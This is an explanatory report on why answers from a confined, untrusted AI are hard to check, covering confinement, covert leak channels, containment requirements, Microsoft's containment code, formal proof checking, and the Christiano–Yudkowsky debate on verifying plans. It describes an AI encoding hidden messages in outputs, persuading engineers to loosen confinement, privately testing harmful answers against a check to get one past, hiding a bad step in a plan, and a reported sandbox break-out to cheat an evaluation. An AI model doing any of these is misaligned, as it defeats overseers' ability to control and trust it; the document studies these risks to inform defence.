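# Why the plans and research advice of a confined, untrusted AI are hard to check

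## Confinement and the answers a confined AI gives

Confinement means running an AI so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators have chosen. Computer scientists also call it containment or boxing. Operators usually confine an AI because nobody knows its goals. Such an AI is untrusted, meaning that its answers may be honest, mistaken or meant to harm. Confinement is especially appealing in discussions of superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, because people who could not outwit such a system might still be able to confine it and ask it questions.

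Confining an AI securely is a hard engineering problem. Even if it is solved, someone still has to decide whether to act on the AI's answers.

### Lampson's leaking program

Confinement was an engineering problem before there were AIs worth confining. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, called a service, on his own confidential data. The service needs the data to do its work, and the customer needs the result, but he fears that the service will also secretly pass the data to the program's owner. Confining the service means ensuring that it can transmit information only to the customer who called it.

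The leaks on Lampson's list range from crude to ingenious. The service can write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or encode it in the amount charged on the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. It can send one bit at a time by opening and closing files, which a second program detects by trying to open the same files. It can also vary how much computing it does between reads and writes, so that another process can recover the message from changes in the system's speed. Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information at all. A rule against calling any other program would close all of them, but he judged that rule "quite impractical".

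For the bill and the covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines what goes into the channel. In the case of the bill, the vendor publishes its pricing rules and the customer calculates the amount himself, so the service can't hide a message in it. Where strict enforcement would take too many resources, the customer can accept a small leak and limit the channel's capacity.

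Confining an untrusted AI still involves an untrusted program and side channels, but the main danger is now that the answer returned to the customer may itself do damage. In Lampson's case, that result is the only message nobody needs to stop. Masking cannot help, because a customer who could determine the AI's answer in advance would have no reason to ask for it.

Lampson recognized that a service can injure its customer either by leaking or by failing to perform as advertised. He knew of no general technical solution to the second problem short of certifying the program. He set it aside, noting that a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas wrong output is evidence the customer can use to claim restitution. That is reasonable for a payroll run but much less reassuring for a national strategy, which may not look wrong until years after people have acted on it, when there may be nobody to claim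 restitution from.

### Three ways an answer can do harm

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom supplied the usual name for an AI that people consult in this way in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They defined an oracle as an AI that does not act on the world except by answering questions. They thought an oracle might be safer than an AI that is free to act, but still potentially dangerous. An AI could be an oracle because its designers succeeded in giving it no wish to do anything else, or because its confinement prevents it from doing anything else. If the AI is untrusted, people can rely only on the confinement, because nobody can vouch for what the AI wants.

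In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered raising AIs inside simulated worlds from which no information could escape. He remarked that a truly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI must have some effect on people to be useful to them, and even watching it lets information out. Operators can narrow the output channel (any route by which information leaves the system, above all the answers that people read), but closing it completely would make the AI useless.

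*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) sets out requirements for a container for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. The container should block unintended channels (including radio interference and the remains of deleted files), keep the AI from tampering with its own logs, and shut the AI down when it trips an alarm. Developers should also be able to rerun any test exactly, wipe the hardware afterwards and keep parallel experiments from communicating. No software available in 2016 met all of these requirements, but Babcock and colleagues believed that developers could build software that did, mostly from existing techniques.

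The container was for testing. It would let researchers run an AI they did not understand and trust the record of what it had computed, but they might still not know whether an answer was worth acting on.

Suppose a confined AI designs a city's new water-treatment plant. The spacing of the lines in the drawing might encode a hidden message for another program, or the file might exploit a flaw in the software that opens it. Babcock and colleagues raise both possibilities for an AI that outputs images. Neither depends on the engineer's judgement, and either might work even if she never looks at the drawing. This is Lampson's problem again, and operators can apply his sort of remedy by redrawing the design in a plain format or limiting how many bits leave the box.

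The AI could also use a covering note to persuade the engineer to skip a review, or to connect it to the plant's control network so that it can "monitor performance". Either step would weaken the confinement without any technical breach. Babcock and colleagues took this risk seriously, partly because of role-played escapes. They suggested that beyond some level of intelligence an untrusted AI should not hold two-way conversations, and that at a still higher level developers should handle even its log files with great care.

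Engineers might build a plant exactly as a confined AI designed it. The design file contains no secret message, and the AI has not tried to win anyone over, but the design has a hidden fault that appears in the first dry summer. The AI may have made a mistake, or it may have chosen the fault for reasons that nobody outside the box can see. In either case, the AI never left the box, and the engineers acted on its behalf by building the plant.

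In practice these harms overlap, because a persuasive note makes people more likely to build a bad design. An operator can throw away the covering note, and redrawing the design plainly can destroy a hidden signal without changing the plant. But the content of the design is what the city asked for, so the operator can't remove it without leaving the city with no plant. Babcock and colleagues mention restricting an AI to a few multiple-choice questions, which they say is effective against an AI talking its way out but severely reduces its usefulness.

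From here on, this report assumes that confinement works, meaning that the AI has no side channel, no exploit, and no operator who will let it out. The remaining harm comes from content that people take out of confinement. This assumption is generous. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*, two OpenAI models broke out of a sandboxed test environment in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code, to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation.

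### What people would ask for

How much danger remains depends a good deal on what people ask the AI. Nobody has a confined superintelligence to consult, so the best guide to what people would ask one is what they already ask ordinary AI systems.

People want AI to produce mathematical proofs. A mathematician at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, believes he has solved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an unreleased version of Claude, according to TechRadar's *An unreleased AI tackled a 150-year-old math problem*. The conjecture dates from 1859 and carries a million-dollar prize. The report is good evidence that people want such proofs from AI, but weaker evidence that the hypothesis has been solved, because the claim still needs a proof that people can read and the acceptance of other mathematicians.

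There is already commercial demand for AI that writes software. The website that hosts Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, for example, also advertises a coding model meant to help engineering teams write better code faster. The larger hope is that AI will produce new designs. *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (The News International, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, expects AI to drive breakthroughs in healthcare, science and mathematics that will reshape society. A breakthrough in healthcare would probably reach people as a molecule, a device or a course of treatment, which someone would have to produce before patients could use it.

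Armed forces are among those seeking plans from AI. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project led by the company Scale AI to bring AI agents into military planning. Senior politicians also turn to AI for policy advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in 2025 that he often used AI services for a second opinion, and drew a lot of criticism for it.

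The last item on the list is alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, announced a new OpenAI team whose goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI would then use large amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work and align superintelligence step by step. For anyone with a confined superintelligence, this may be the most tempting request of all, because a good answer would tell them how to build a system that did not need confining.

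Requests for proofs, alignment research and policy advice differ in how much harm a bad answer could do and how soon anyone would notice. A false proof wastes some mathematicians' time. A false result in alignment research could persuade a developer to release a system it shouldn't, and a government may follow a mistaken policy for years before seeing the results. In all of these cases, secure confinement does not help people tell good answers from bad ones.

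### What Microsoft expects containment to achieve

Microsoft is a useful case because Suleyman, its AI chief, has publicly committed to containment and said a fair amount about its purpose. When the company set up its superintelligence team in November 2025, it promised to put human control ahead of maximum capability (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). The stated goal was "humanist superintelligence", which Suleyman defines as advanced AI designed to remain controllable, aligned and in service to humanity. He has since told Bloomberg that containment and alignment are "red lines" for releasing superintelligent tools (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*).

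Suleyman treats alignment and containment as separate jobs. Alignment makes a model follow the goals that people set for it. Containment, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman*, means reducing a system's autonomy, deciding which tools it may use and keeping it within its intended environment. This is looser than an oracle's confinement, because an AI that books flights and edits files could count as contained in Suleyman's sense if somebody had approved the tools.

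The draft code of conduct that Microsoft published on 14 September 2026 requires its models to be subordinate, aligned and contained, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. The models may not resist correction or shutdown, expand their own goals or hide their reasoning from reviewers, and they must fail a task if the only way to finish it is to break a rule. Microsoft accepts that this will mean a narrower system. The company also intends to train its models on the code, Suleyman said in an interview covered by The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*.

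A limit on which tools a model can reach works regardless of the model's goals, but a rule the model learns in training works only if the training succeeded. Much of what the code classifies as control therefore depends on alignment, and with an untrusted AI, people do not know whether alignment has succeeded.

Suleyman wrote in a September 2026 essay, quoted in CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings*, that controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity would be a challenge "far greater than anything we've ever faced". In his most recent statement, an interview with the news site Axios on 30 November 2026, he said developers should not build a system they cannot align. The News International reports him as adding that "we should stop entirely" in that case. He also warned that a model able to roam free might harm humanity.

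According to these statements, containment would keep an AI inside its intended environment and leave people able to correct it or switch it off, with some loss of capability. Those would be real gains, and they bear directly on the July break-out. But the limits concern the AI's conduct, and a model could obey all of them and still return a bad economic plan. The bans on hidden reasoning and large-scale manipulation come closest to addressing the quality of answers. They might well help a minister follow the argument for the plan, but she could understand every step and still be unable to tell whether the plan would work.

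Suleyman could fairly reply that he never asked containment to do this, since he also demands alignment. A developer that followed his latest rule would not build a superintelligence it could not align. The problem arises if a developer has built one, believes it is probably aligned and cannot make sure. Containment then gives the developer time to study the system, and the system may be the most capable source of advice on how to study it.

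## What makes an answer checkable before anyone acts on it

A developer who asks a confined system for research advice is in much the same position as the city that asked for a water-treatment plant. Each has an answer to read and must decide whether to act on it. An answer is checkable if its users can establish, before acting on it and without trusting its source, that it is good enough to act on. That takes four things:

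- **A clear standard of success.** People have to agree in advance on what a good answer would do.
- **An affordable test.** Checking must cost less than producing an equally good answer without the AI, or people might as well do the work themselves.
- **A timely result.** The test has to finish before anyone takes a step they can't reverse.
- **A test that the source can't game.** Bad answers should fail even if the source is trying to get them through.

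The combination to a locked safe meets all of these conditions. The result is clear, trying the combination takes seconds, nobody has to commit to anything first, and a liar can't make a wrong combination work. Few of the answers people want from a superintelligence are this easy to check, and formal proofs come closest.

### Machine-checked proof

Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them, which works well but not perfectly. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw, which was an honest mistake.

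A proof assistant does this step without relying on the reader's judgement. Lean, a widely used one, is a programming language in which an author writes both a theorem and its proof as code. A program then checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. If one step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof, however persuasive the accompanying explanation or eminent the author. Users still have to make sure that the code adds no axioms of its own and never uses the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept an unfinished step without proof.

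Once a proof exists as Lean code, checking it takes little more than computer time, and the check can run before anyone relies on the theorem. A hostile source could get a false proof accepted only by finding a bug in Lean itself.

The remaining gap is that the theorem may be stated wrongly. Suppose someone wants a proof of the twin prime conjecture, which holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes exactly two apart, such as 11 and 13. He writes in Lean that beyond any number there are two primes no more than two apart, but forgets to require that the two primes be different. An AI can then pick the same prime twice, and Lean will accept the proof because it correctly proves what he wrote. Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so people have to check that the statement matches what they meant.

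Checking what a statement says is usually much less work than checking its proof, since the statement may take a page and the proof hundreds. The work grows if the statement rests on a long chain of definitions, and grows further if the AI wrote those definitions too.

A different mismatch can occur when an AI supplies two versions of a proof, a paper for people to read and Lean code for a computer to check. OpenAI released both in September 2026, when it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two versions in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they differ. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function. The nearest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the code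 proves a different bound from the one in the paper and uses a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues show how this can happen with a much simpler example. They gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which can't be right, because at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the code. An AI that revises its code until Lean accepts it doesn't need to keep the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, it has to find another.

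OpenAI's written proof may still be correct, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Hansen thinks the Lean code does describe a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can therefore rely on the code, provided the formal statement is right. But the code doesn't help anyone who wants to use the paper's four-derivative lemma in their own work, because Lean never checked that lemma.

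A program may not be able to compare the two versions automatically in every case. Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no computer can solve in every case. That result concerns all possible texts. A competent mathematician can still compare one formal statement with one conjecture, and for many purposes people need only that comparison.

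### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They are a clear example of an AI producing proofs faster than people can read them. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

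Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. In OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, all ten arguments came with a Lean certificate. OpenAI says that some of the results without a formal proof could contain problems. It promises quick fixes and plans to add more formal proofs.

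The first errors were found within a day of release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs, according to Techno-Science.

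Outside confirmation of particular manuscripts is harder to find. The collection includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how hard it is to solve certain problems even approximately. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that when OpenAI published the collection, mathematicians had not confirmed this or the other headline claims, and the independent advisory group OpenAI had consulted had not endorsed the findings. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, but also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean verification.

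Experts can't always fill that gap by reading. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The proof may still be correct, but if a specialist can't follow it and no Lean version exists, nobody has a practical way to check it.

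Outsiders could not check another of OpenAI's results when the company announced it. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do, and that the committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. The caution is understandable, but it means everyone else has to take the company and its committee at their word.

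### How a false proof convinces its readers

Some false proofs are unreadable, but others read very well. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) asked GPT-5 to prove five new conjectures in their specialty, submodular maximization, which is the study of choosing the best set of items when each additional item tends to add less value than the last. They wanted unpublished conjectures that a strong student could settle within a day. For each one, they gave the model one or two related papers and withheld the answer they expected.

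GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs for three of the five. For one of those, it derived a result that refuted the conjecture Feldman and Karbasi had in mind. Its proofs for the other two were wrong, but they looked plausible and even convincing until a detailed examination showed deep flaws.

One error in the fourth proof illustrates what the examination involved. In simplified form, the proof shows that a quantity is at least A × B, where B is usually less than one, then drops B and claims that the quantity is at least A. This is like knowing that a bag holds at least half of 100 coins and concluding that it holds at least 100. GPT-5 even wrote that B was at most one, which is why B couldn't be dropped. But the step is part of a long chain of inequalities, most of which look standard. The proof also uses a technique that works for submodular functions but fails for the broader class in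 the conjecture.

GPT-5 is an old model by now, and its successors would probably do better on these conjectures, but the difficulty of checking answers has changed less. Feldman and Karbasi, experts who had written the problems themselves, still found the checking so laborious that they limited the study to five conjectures and one model. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers its model's attempts at ten research problems, likewise says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

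*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) explains that a single wrong claim in the middle of a proof is easy to miss because every later step can follow correctly from it. A reader who checks those steps one at a time then finds nothing wrong.

People can't simply have another AI do the reading, either. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of AI graders for university-level proofs, one algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement. Some AI solvers wrote one by inventing algebraic facts. Human graders gave those answers zero, while nearly every leading AI judge gave them 0.9 out of 1. Lean would have rejected them, because it checks each step against formal rules instead of following the argument as a reader would.

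### Software, drugs and strategies

In software, a specification corresponds to the theorem's statement and has the same gap. Suppose a customer specifies a program that takes a list of numbers and returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The customer also needs to say that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. That takes one extra line, but nobody could write down everything a hospital wants from its records system.

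Developers usually test software on examples rather than prove that it meets its specification. A program that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 500,000 years. Testers can find accidental bugs with far fewer tests because such bugs tend to affect many inputs. But a hostile programmer can write code that misbehaves only on one input of his choosing, which testers will almost certainly never try.

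Software is easier to check before anyone acts on it. Its users can run it on copied data and delete it if they don't like the results, at least until they connect it to a power grid or a payment system.

A drug candidate can also have a clear standard set in advance, such as preventing a certain number of strokes over two years compared with a placebo. Testing it in a clinical trial costs far more than it might cost to design the molecule with an AI. But a company that found its own molecule would also have to run trials, and since most candidates that enter human trials fail, it would probably have to pay for several. Testing also proceeds in stages, from cells and animals to small groups of volunteers and then to thousands of patients. A bad drug can do irreversible harm to some of those people, but the stages limit how many people take it.

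The AI can't make a useless drug work by arguing for it, but it could choose a molecule whose harms the trial is too small or too short to detect. If a side effect kills one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that nobody will die from it in a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people. If the harm appears only after ten years, a two-year trial will miss it however many people take part.

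A national strategy meets none of these conditions well. People disagree about what the country should be trying to achieve, and nobody can run the country twice to compare results. A government can sometimes pilot part of a strategy in one region, but the full strategy's effects appear only after the government has signed treaties and closed industries. Until then, its leaders have to rely largely on arguments, which the strategy's author can choose.

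### Whether checking is easier than producing

Much of the work that people hope to delegate to AI is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a strategy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argued that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that experience in almost every field of research and development suggests otherwise. He thinks this kind of work is generally far easier to check than to produce.

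In computer science, Christiano says, people can recognize a good paper that they could not have written, and in the theoretical part of the field even a mediocre researcher can spot an important new idea. A machine-learning paper seldom contains enough data to settle its own claims, but other people can inspect the code or repeat the experiment. He adds that checking that quantum mechanics explains known phenomena is far easier than inventing the theory, and that someone who can run experiments on a new graphics chip can find out whether it works without knowing how to build one. He expects checking to be easier than inventing in philosophy and alignment too, especially if authors must supply a convincing justification, though he concedes that the evidence there is less objective.

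In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion by considering the things in his house. He believes that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find it bad in ways he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

Wentworth's best-known example is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It uses air from the room to carry away its waste heat and blows that air out of the window. Warm air from outside then leaks in around the doors and windows to replace it. A buyer standing in front of the machine feels a cold breeze and concludes that it works. To discover the fault, she would have to ask where the replacement air comes from, or compare the temperature across the room with what a two-hose model achieves. He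 thinks the energy ratings for portable air conditioners are bad too, so the label wouldn't help her.

Wentworth expects the same trouble when people delegate alignment research to AI. The people delegating won't know what to pay attention to, so they will miss important faults in the work. He thinks delegating most of the research has a real chance of succeeding, though he expects it would usually fail.

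In the discussion under his essay, he added a harder case. A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that the company can launch only once, and the launch fails. The worker who built the backup connector may be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether he did his job properly. He lacks the information he would need, and paying closer attention to the connector wouldn't supply it.

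Several readers objected that Wentworth set the standard too high. They argued that a buyer needs a refrigerator worth its price, not the best possible one, and that people gain enormously from relying on things they couldn't have made. One reader had found that popular products usually contain clever features he hadn't appreciated. Another pointed out that a code reviewer can reject whatever she can't follow, or ask for a simpler version. The remaining risk is that she is confident but wrong, which he thought was rare with a good reviewer.

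The air conditioner example only partly supports Wentworth's argument, because a buyer can confirm the fault with a thermometer once someone has explained it. Christiano makes a similar point about deliberate deception. He accepts that someone could build hardware that merely looks useful, but thinks recognizing a good argument against it would be easier than designing the fake. Such an explanation or argument helps the buyer only if someone produces it and it reaches her before she pays.

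Christiano's examples don't cover cases like Wentworth's one-time launch, where a failure can't be corrected by trying again. A chip reveals most of its faults in use, and a company that tries a bad one loses some money and buys another. Christiano is probably right that checking is easier than producing for most ordinary research, but it may still not be easy enough. If people would need a thousand years to produce an answer and a hundred years to check it, checking is ten times easier but too slow for anyone who has to decide this year.

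### What P and NP leave out

People in this dispute often appeal to the question in computer science of whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can efficiently check a proposed solution. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anybody can confirm on paper that 83 × 97 works. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some problems are much harder to solve than to check.

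The analogy applies only if someone has written down the test. Wentworth gives the example of choosing the refrigerator that is best for him according to his own long-term values. He couldn't write a program that accepts the right refrigerator and rejects the others, even if it contained a perfect simulation of him, because neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses matches those values exactly. If an AI gave him a formal proof that one model was best, he wouldn't know whether the proof made the right assumptions about his values. Checking the proof in Lean wouldn't solve this problem, just as it wouldn't help the man who forgot to say that his two primes must be different.

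Wentworth describes such choices as lying outside NP. One of his readers said instead that choosing a refrigerator isn't a problem in the computer scientist's sense, since nobody can describe even a slow procedure for solving it. That seems the better description. Whether P equals NP has no bearing on questions that nobody can state precisely, which include most questions about national policy.

Even a precise question may have an answer that is slow to check. For example, someone might ask how many different ways there are to satisfy every yes-or-no condition on a list. A computer could count them by trying every combination, but this would be far too slow for a long list. Computer scientists generally believe that there is no quick way to check someone else's count either.

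### Why the source matters

The makers of Wentworth's air conditioner would presumably be happy to sell a good one if buyers could tell the difference. An untrusted AI may want people to accept a bad answer, and in that case the same check protects them much less. Some invented numbers illustrate how much less.

Suppose a source isn't trying to deceive anyone, but 1% of its answers are harmful by accident. A check passes 10% of the harmful answers and 90% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 answers, 1,000 are harmful, and 100 of those pass. Of the 99,000 good answers, 89,100 pass. So 100 of the 89,200 answers that pass are harmful, or about 0.11%, which most people would find reassuring.

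Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the source is hostile. A hostile source thinks up 50 harmful answers, tries each one privately against its own model of the check, and submits one that will pass. If the model is accurate and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The hostile source therefore succeeds about 99.5% of the time. The share of harmful answers among those that pass becomes:

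(0.1 × 0.995 + 0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.1 × 0.995 + 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.891) ≈ 11%

When the source isn't hostile, the proportion of all answers that are harmful and pass the check is 0.001, and the proportion that are good and pass is 0.891. If the source is hostile, an answer that passes the same check is about a hundred times more likely to be harmful.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the 50 attempts are independent. If they are all variations on one flaw, the check may catch all of them or none, and 50 attempts are then no more likely to get past it than one. The table shows results with and without independence, along with results for a check that misses only 1% of harmful answers.

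| Share of harmful answers the check misses | No hostile source | 10% chance of a hostile source, one try | 10% chance of a hostile source, 50 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11% | 1.3% | 11% |
| 1% | 0.011% | 0.14% | 4.7% |

Making the check ten times better cuts the risk from honest mistakes by a factor of ten, but it cuts the risk from a hostile source with 50 independent tries by little more than half. Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent. However, a capable source might learn from each failure, or it might know from the start which flaws people overlook, in which case one try could be enough.

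Confinement doesn't stop the AI from privately testing answers against its guess at what the check looks for, because this happens in its reasoning and it outputs only the answer it chooses. Operators can make the check harder to predict by keeping its details secret, varying it from one answer to the next, or hiding from the AI which of its earlier answers passed.

One of Wentworth's readers also suggested that a sensible overseer would know the source might be hostile and would give it tasks that are especially easy to verify. On those tasks, a false answer can be so unlikely to pass that repeated attempts hardly help the AI. If the chance is one in a million, 50 independent tries raise it to only one in 20,000. A machine-checked proof can offer this protection, as long as the people who asked for it wrote the statement to be proved themselves and got it right.

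## Strategic plans: why reading a plan does not reveal its consequences

Operators can protect themselves by asking only for answers that are easy to test. Strategic plans rarely are, although governments and companies would badly want them from a superintelligence. Every plan rests on a claim that its steps will produce the intended result. The reader can see the steps, but has to work out their result independently or trust the author.

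Suppose a small country buys most of its gas from a neighbor that is threatening to cut off the supply. The government asks a confined AI how to get through the winter without giving in. The AI returns a long plan in which the government leases a floating terminal to import gas by ship, fills its underground storage by October, pays factories to close on the coldest days, and quietly signs an agreement with a friendlier country to share supplies. The AI predicts that if the government does all this, the neighbor will back down by January.

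### What a reader can test in a plan

The plan has a goal, a model of the world, a sequence of actions and a set of predictions about how other people will respond. Ministers can read the goal and ask whether it is the one they had in mind. "Getting through the winter" might mean that no household loses its heating, or only that the government doesn't fall. If the ministers don't notice which meaning the AI chose, they may approve a plan that heats the capital but not the villages. This is like leaving a condition out of a theorem, except that ministers may disagree about what the missing condition is.

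The model of the world includes facts such as how much gas the storage holds and how fast demand rises as the temperature falls. Engineers can measure the storage and compare the demand figures with past winters, but they have no data for conditions that have never occurred, such as a month of hard frost with the pipeline shut. Missing facts are even harder to notice. If the harbor freezes in February and the plan doesn't mention it, the gas ships won't be able to get in, even if every sentence in the plan is true.

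Actions are the easiest part of a plan to inspect. Officials can find out whether a floating terminal is for rent, whether it can arrive by October and whether the law allows them to pay factories to close. They can even rehearse the closures by asking the factories to shut for an afternoon. From these checks, officials learn whether they can carry out the plan, but much less about what will happen if they do.

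That depends largely on other people. Richer countries may outbid the government for the gas. The friendly country may break its agreement when its own citizens are cold, and the hostile neighbor may cut the electricity cable too. Officials can test the plan in a war game where experienced diplomats play the neighbor, and this might well expose a blunder. But the game shows how the diplomats think the neighbor would respond, and the officials can't ask the neighbor without revealing the plan. Once newspapers report on the floating terminal, the neighbor may decide to cut off the gas in September, before the storage is full. A prediction that was correct when the AI made it can become false because people have started acting on it.

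### How small doubts add up

Suppose the plan has 40 steps, all of which have to work, and the officials are 99% sure of each. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them work is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. An official could be confident in every step and still approve a plan with about a one-in-three chance of failing.

| Confidence in each step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
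|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

To be 95% sure of a 40-step plan, the officials would have to be about 99.87% sure of each step. Few people can tell 99% certainty from 99.87% when judging a foreign government.

Steps in real plans are seldom independent, since a mild winter would help with nearly all of them and a hard one would strain them all. If the forty steps only ever fail together, the plan has a 99% chance of success, the same as a single step. If no two steps ever fail together, their 1% risks add up to 40%, and the plan has a 60% chance of success. Officials who know only that each step is 99% safe can therefore conclude only that the plan's chance of success is between 60% and 99%.

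Competent planners avoid depending on every step. If each step of a 40-step plan worked 99% of the time and had an equally reliable, independent backup, the plan would succeed about 99.6% of the time. This is a good reason to ask for plans with plenty of slack, though they take more resources.

These figures are calculated as if failures happened by chance. A hostile AI would need to include only one bad step among the 40, and it could choose the step where the officials were most likely to be confident and mistaken.

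### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky thinks that finding more people to read plans carefully would not solve the problem. His *AGI Ruin*, published in 2022 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, is a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Points 28 to 30 concern people who hope to read an AI's plan and carry it out only once they are satisfied that it is safe. These points rely on his earlier argument that somebody will have to perform a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His stock example is burning all the specialized chips that AI developers use. He doesn't advocate this, but thinks it slightly overstates how much power the real act would take.

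With that background, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Saving the world from unaligned AI takes a pivotal act.
2. People don't know how to perform one themselves, or they could do it now without the AI.
3. A plan for one must therefore use something the AI has worked out and people don't know. At the very least, the AI knows that this sequence of actions leads to the result people want.
4. The AI is better than people at thinking about the subject of the plan. It considers options they would never consider, and they can't foresee everything that would follow from its answer.
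5. The plan takes effect through the real world, which is vast and which people only partly understand. They can't tell whether its consequences will be good by inspecting the plan.
6. So people can't use their own knowledge to work out all the results of the plan before carrying it out.
7. Therefore no output of such an AI is both checkable by humans and enough to save the world safely.

The third premise supports the argument less than it seems to, because people may be able to check an answer they couldn't have found, such as the combination to a safe. The argument therefore depends on the fourth and fifth premises, which concern what people can foresee after reading the plan.

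The sixth step also sets a very high standard, because nobody works out all the results of anything. A town that builds a bridge doesn't know who will meet and marry because of it. People usually need to know only that a plan is good enough to act on, which can be true even if they can't foresee most of its effects.

Yudkowsky points out that people couldn't guarantee the effects of a plan by a human no smarter than themselves if that human was trying to fool them. The unforeseen effects of a bridge are mostly harmless because nobody chose them to do damage, but a hostile planner would put the damage in the effects that readers can't foresee.

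*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives the views of eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team on the list. Point 28, about options and consequences that people can't foresee, was among those they agreed with most. One member strongly agreed with point 29, that the real world is too opaque for people to judge a plan by inspecting it. Another mostly agreed but suggested that people might be able to judge the consequences indirectly by evaluating the AI's reasoning. Point 30, which contains the conclusion, was among the most controversial. One critic argued that verification is easier than generation, and another objected to the idea of a pivotal act.

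Christiano shares that second objection. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he calls the claim that people couldn't verify such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He also denies that anyone needs a single decisive act, because he thinks aligned AI systems could reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research and convincingly demonstrating how dangerous unaligned AI is. He expects early powerful systems to carry out big technological projects by combining abilities they learned on smaller tasks with quick feedback, and he expects many humans to work alongside them at first.

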